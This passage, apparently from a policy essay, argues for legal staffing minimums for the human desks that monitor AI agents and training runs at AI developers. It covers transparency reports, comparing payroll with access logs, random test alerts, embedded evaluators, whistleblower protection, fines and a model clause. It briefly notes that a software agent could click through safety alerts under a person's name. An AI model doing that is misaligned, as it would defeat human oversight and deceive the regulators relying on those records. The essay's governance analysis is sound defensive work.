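Assessors who are too independent may not understand the work. In the British trials, managers and even former operators said they were too removed from the work of the control room to complete the scenario test. Brabazon and Conlin recommend a team of experienced and inexperienced operators, led by someone outside their line of management. A developer could do the same by having monitors from different shifts work through the scenarios with an embedded evaluator in charge.

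All these conditions reduce the number of people who qualify. The hypothetical developer would need about 11 monitors, 15 alert reviewers and, for a three-week launch, 16 testers, a total of 42 people, not counting security and research staff. If every developer had to hire such a team at once, they would recruit from each other and from the organisations meant to check them. California gave hospitals more than four years to prepare for nurse ratios, but a delay that long would leave AI developers without a minimum for several generations of models.

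A regulator could start with the monitoring desk, which needs the fewest people. It could tie the requirement to activity, as the NRC does when it requires fewer operators for a reactor that isn't running. A developer that can't staff the desk overnight could then pause its agents and training runs for eight hours. Keeping two people on duty for the other 16 hours would take seven monitors instead of ten or eleven. The developer would lose a third of its running time until it hired the rest. A leading developer would probably hire them quickly, but a smaller one might fall further behind.

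## How a minimum could be checked and enforced at AI developers

A rule that requires two monitors at all hours works only if somebody outside the company can find out that one was missing, and if the penalty is larger than what the company saved by breaking the rule. In the earlier condition for keeping a rule, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty. AI developers now publish so little about their safety staff that an outsider has almost no chance of noticing a missing monitor.

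### Publishing staff numbers

The EU already requires large social media companies to publish staffing figures. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, makes them report at least every six months how many people they assign to content moderation in each official EU language, but the law sets no minimum number.

The first transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, in November 2023, were hard to compare, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) shows. X, formerly Twitter, reported 2,294 moderators worldwide but covered only 11 of the EU's 24 official languages. LinkedIn left out English. Snapchat listed staff for "language support" without saying whether they moderated content, and Google warned readers not to add its figures together. The first reports in a common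 format did not come out until February 2026, according to the European Commission. A law for AI developers should set a common reporting format from the start.

The reports did help regulators. X's next report showed 20% fewer moderators, covering seven EU languages instead of 11, according to Euronews' *X urged to answer content moderation questions* (2024). In May 2024 the Commission demanded more information and gave X nine days to answer questions about moderation staff. The Commission could fine X for false or incomplete answers (European Commission, 2024). An earlier X report was already part of the basis for formal proceedings, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*.

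But X kept cutting moderators. A Social Media Today report from early 2026 puts their number at 1,059, 54% below the 2,294 X first reported. The report describes both figures as EU staff, but X originally called the 2,294 its global team, so the true fall may differ. The Commission learned from X's disclosures where to look, but X had not fallen below any required number.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, got more detail by asking one company specific questions. Its notices are enforceable and carry civil penalties, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. eSafety sent X a notice in June 2023 and published the results in January 2024. Its *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* gives X's own figures for the period since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. The number of trust and safety staff had fallen by a third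 worldwide, but the number of safety engineers had fallen by 80%, and the number of moderators X employed directly by more than half.

A single total would have hidden the loss of engineers. If a team of 300 includes 50 engineers and loses 40 of them along with 60 other people, the total falls by only a third. Article 42 would not have revealed this either, because it covers moderators but not the engineers who build their tools.

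Regulators could soon ask AI developers similar questions. The EU's AI Office can send them requests for information. In California, large developers must already send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, as Kodama and Chen explain. The legislature could require that summary to include a table of safety staff. The table should count staff for each safety function separately, because a company that chooses its own definition of safety staff can report almost any total it likes.

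### What investors can find out

Anthropic now also has to answer to public shareholders. Its listing in November raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). US securities law forbids a listed company to mislead investors about facts that matter to them. If Anthropic told investors that two people watched its agents at all hours when its rosters showed only one, shareholders could sue if the share price fell on the discovery. At that valuation, a 1% fall would reduce the company's market value by about $15 billion.

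The law does much less about silence or vagueness. A claim that "hundreds" of people work on safety is hard to disprove. The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus run to about 94 pages and warn that its models may take harmful actions, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to argue that the company misled them. Shareholders who want more safety staff also can't outvote the founders, who control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

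### Comparing records

A regulator could require monthly payroll data on the hours worked in each safety role, as US nursing homes must provide. Payroll is weaker evidence at an AI developer, because salaried engineers earn the same whether or not they turn up for the night shift, so the regulator would need a second record. Access logs are the obvious choice, because staff who monitor alerts have to sign in to read them and the system can record the time of every decision.

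Suppose a desk must have two people at all hours. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the desk needs 1,440 staff hours, and the company's roster shows all of them. But the access logs show two people signed in for 620 hours and only one for the other 100. Meal breaks might explain gaps scattered through the day, but not 100 hours that all fall between midnight and 6 a.m.

The company can falsify logs as well. Colleagues can share a password, a monitor can stay signed in while asleep, and at an AI developer a software agent could click through alerts under a person's name. Random checks would make this easier to detect. The regulator could send a harmless test alert at an unpredictable time, without warning company managers, and call both monitors to ask how they interpret it. If the desk is short-handed 5% of the time, 20 checks have a 64% chance of catching it at least once, and 60 checks have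 a 95% chance. At five checks a month, 60 would take a year.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice calls for staff hours by role or access logs. A developer could promise in its framework to provide them, but others could then use them to prove that it had broken its own rule.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, and an auditor could compare a year of rosters with a year of logs. An auditor who checks only current staffing has the same problem as a nursing home inspector, because the company can add staff for the week of the visit. Auditors may also be scarce. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that a market in independent assurance doesn't exist yet, so the government should do the checking at first.

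An embedded evaluator is present on ordinary days too. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The outsiders could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, he writes in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it.

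Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of the outside evaluator METR had started working inside the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

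The same report says both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the talks. The two companies also choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, welcomes the access but argues that, because the companies have intellectual property to protect, it falls short of the employee-like access they promised.

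"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He wants the team to grow as models become more capable. Six people working 32 hours a week provide 192 hours in total, at a company of about 5,300 employees. Krell is probably right about a full audit, but checking a staffing minimum is a much smaller job. One evaluator might compare a month of rosters and logs in a day or two.

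But somebody has to assign the evaluators to check staffing. Bank examiners had legal access to TD Bank for years and still relied on what managers told them about its monitoring. METR also has no power to stop a training run if it finds safety posts unstaffed. It can only report the problem to Anthropic, which decides what to do.

### Employees who report a breach

People on a night shift can tell that a colleague is missing without checking logs. Suppose 11 people take turns at a monitoring desk that is regularly short-handed, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 69% chance that at least one will report it. If fear of losing their jobs lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 20%.

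SB 53 gives some protection to employees in California who assess or manage risk. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe even if the company has broken no law, as Kodama and Chen explain. A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on its investigation.

These protections have gaps. One missing monitor is unlikely to count as a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, so an employee would usually have to rely on the separate protection for reporting that the company broke its own framework. That protection is of little use unless the framework sets a minimum number of staff. Anonymous reporting offers little protection when only 11 people could have written the report. The law protects reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside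 evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR, according to Clubic, but this doesn't give them a legal right to do so. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October over an alleged leak to a safety organisation.

Congress could close some of these gaps by protecting whistleblowers at AI developers. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that this protection might win enough votes in both parties to override a presidential veto, though he is less sure of this than he is for some other measures.

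### Comparing fines with wages

Suppose a developer saves $20 million a year by not employing 50 safety staff at $400,000 each. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

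Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The third quarter's $16.8 billion brought revenue for the first nine months of 2026 to about $33.1 billion. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for each maximum fine to deter a company of that size. It ignores the company's own accident losses and uses the earlier figure of $100 million for a month's lead over a rival.

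| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed if the firm saves only wages | Chance needed if it also gains a month's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 or RAISE Act, one violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53, one violation a week for a year | $52 million | 38% | No chance is high enough |
| RAISE Act, one violation a week for a year | $154 million | 13% | 78% |
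| EU AI Act, on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 15% | 87% |
| EU AI Act, on nine months of 2026 revenue | $993 million | 2% | 12% |

The weekly rows apply only if a court would treat each week without the team as a separate violation. If it treated the whole year as one violation, the state fine would be a twentieth of the wages saved. California had the same problem with its hospital fines until it made each day a separate violation.

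On these figures, California's fines may be too small to matter, while the EU's are large enough to deter even a company racing a rival. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though. In California, a breach is easy to prove if the company has published a staffing number. The EU's code requires only "appropriate" resources, so the Commission would have to prove that 20 people were too few.

Lawsuits by people harmed by a model add to *L*, the loss the company itself expects from accidents. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from such claims. But Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability alone gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. If no insurer covers those accidents, there will also be no insurer to inspect the monitoring desk.

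### Stopping work and limiting growth

A rule could instead forbid any large training run or release while a required post is empty. Companies would be more tempted to break this rule, because doing so would gain them the whole value of launching on time. But releases are public, so the regulator would know about each one and would only have to check whether the required posts were filled. Training runs are easier to hide, although an embedded evaluator would probably notice one.

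The US government has already held back models without a rule of this kind. According to ARI, in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect kept Anthropic from freely releasing its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure instead. Amodei's November proposal would give the government legal authority to block models it considers unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The proposal would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors.

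A staffing minimum would work well with that wait if the 60 days began only once every required post was filled. A company that took 30 days to fill its posts would then wait 90 days in total, while one that had hired in advance would still wait 60. Companies that wanted to keep a lead over competitors would therefore have a reason to hire early.

Companies could try to avoid the rule by splitting a large run into several small ones, or by calling a release a "preview". They could also keep a model for internal use, where it might do as much harm as a public one. The rule should therefore be based on the total computing power used over several months, and it should cover internal use. It should also allow brief absences, as the rules for nuclear plants do, because a company that has to stop a costly run whenever a monitor falls ill will be tempted to hide the absence.

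A cap on growth suits a lasting shortage of safety staff. Regulators capped TD Bank's assets until it repaired its compliance programme. At an AI developer, the cap should cover whatever creates work for safety staff, such as the number of agents running at once. A company with 30,000 agents and enough reviewers for 20,000 would have to switch off 10,000 agents until it hired more reviewers. It could respond by giving each remaining agent more to do, so the regulator would also need to count alerts or actions. No AI regulator has a clear power to impose such a cap today, though a company might accept one to settle a case.

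### Why developers can't simply agree on a number

All these measures put a developer at less of a disadvantage when its rivals face them too. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). That autumn, for example, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes, and Anthropic announced its six-week training delay later in November. A common minimum would not remove the pressure to build faster, but no company would fall behind because it alone had filled its safety posts.

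The developers take a legal risk if they agree on that minimum among themselves. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down after Amodei's September essay, and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They argue that antitrust law doesn't let rivals decide together that "competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

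The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A minimum set by law would therefore avoid their complaint, and one that a single developer adopted for itself should too. An agreement among developers to keep two people at a desk also restricts competition much less than an agreement to slow down, unless it delays releases while posts are empty. The claims are unproven, but they may make company lawyers cautious.

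Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss some safety issues with each other. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for one, and the Trump administration rejected the idea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Without a waiver, legislation is the safest way to set a common staffing minimum.

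### Developers abroad, small firms and captured regulators

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind US models, by Amodei's estimate. That would be a strong objection to a staffing minimum if it slowed US companies by six months. But keeping two monitors on duty around the clock takes 10.5 people, or $4.2 million a year at the same salaries, and needn't delay a company that hires in time. Countries can also apply the rule to foreign developers that offer models in their markets, much as ports inspect foreign ships. The EU's AI Act already covers developers of the largest models deployed in the EU, wherever the developers are based. The objection still partly holds, because this approach doesn't reach a model that a foreign company uses only at home.

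The cost is trivial for the leading developers. A 50-person team at $20 million a year would take 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026. It would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, SB 53's threshold for large developers, and 40% at one earning $50 million. Exempting small companies would remove this burden, but a small company can also train a dangerous model. A better rule would tie most of the requirement to the number of alerts, so that a company with few agents needs few reviewers. It would require a night desk only at companies that train or run the most capable models, though the desk would still be a real barrier for a new company doing that work.

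Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raises a broader objection to Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He argues that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch. This is a fair criticism of a general power to block dangerous models, since an official has to judge what is dangerous. A staffing minimum leaves officials less discretion, because a court can establish whether two people were at a desk. Companies can still lobby over the required number, so the regulator should publish its formula and the measurements behind it.

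### A model clause

The figures in this clause are examples, like those in the previous section.

1. While a large training run is in progress, or more than 1,000 AI agents are running inside the company, a developer shall keep two qualified people on duty to monitor them. Each shall have authority to pause any run.
2. The developer shall employ enough reviewers to judge every alert within a day. It shall recalculate the number each month by the regulator's published formula, and before any change that would reduce alerts.
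3. A person counts only after passing a drill on the current systems within six months, and only toward one duty at a time. Software doesn't count. Testing and security teams shall meet their own minimums.
4. If a post stays empty for more than two hours, the developer shall pause its large runs and agents and release no new model until it fills the post.
5. The developer shall send the regulator monthly hours by role, with payroll and access logs. The regulator may test the desk at any time.
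6. Each day of violation carries a penalty of up to 0.03% of the previous year's turnover.
7. Only the regulator may grant a waiver. It shall last no more than 14 days, and the regulator shall publish its reasons. The developer shall release no new model during a waiver.

The clause works best against false records, because a company would have to make its payroll match its access logs and still pass random tests. Those tests would catch a sleeping monitor only if one took place while the monitor was asleep. For a company with turnover of $33.1 billion, the daily penalty could reach $9.9 million. If a month's lead is worth $100 million, each day is worth about $3.3 million, so a chance of detection just above one in three would be enough to deter a violation.

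A developer would find it harder to redefine terms to get around this clause than around a rule about "safety staff", because the clause counts people doing a particular job at a particular hour, whatever their titles. Its lawyers would probably focus on the words "agent" and "large" instead. The developer could merge ten agents into one large one to stay under 1,000, or argue that a run wasn't "large", so the regulator would have to keep both definitions up to date.

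The drills and separate minimums limit substitution, but a company could still replace experienced monitors with recruits who had only just passed. It could also take people from safety research, which the clause doesn't cover because nobody can calculate how many researchers are enough.

The minimum number of reviewers rises with the number of alerts, so it shouldn't become outdated as the company grows. The minimum for the desk stays at two people, who couldn't judge 50 urgent alerts in time if they all came in a single night. The regulator would need night drills with several alarms at once to discover this before a real emergency.

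The ban on releases during a waiver removes one reason to ask for a waiver, because a company can't use it to get ahead of a rival. But the clause has little defence against repeal. A legislature can delete it, as CMS deleted the nursing home minimum before any home had to comply. California's nurses kept their ratio with a strong union and a lawsuit, but an AI developer might have only 11 monitors, who would probably struggle to do the same.
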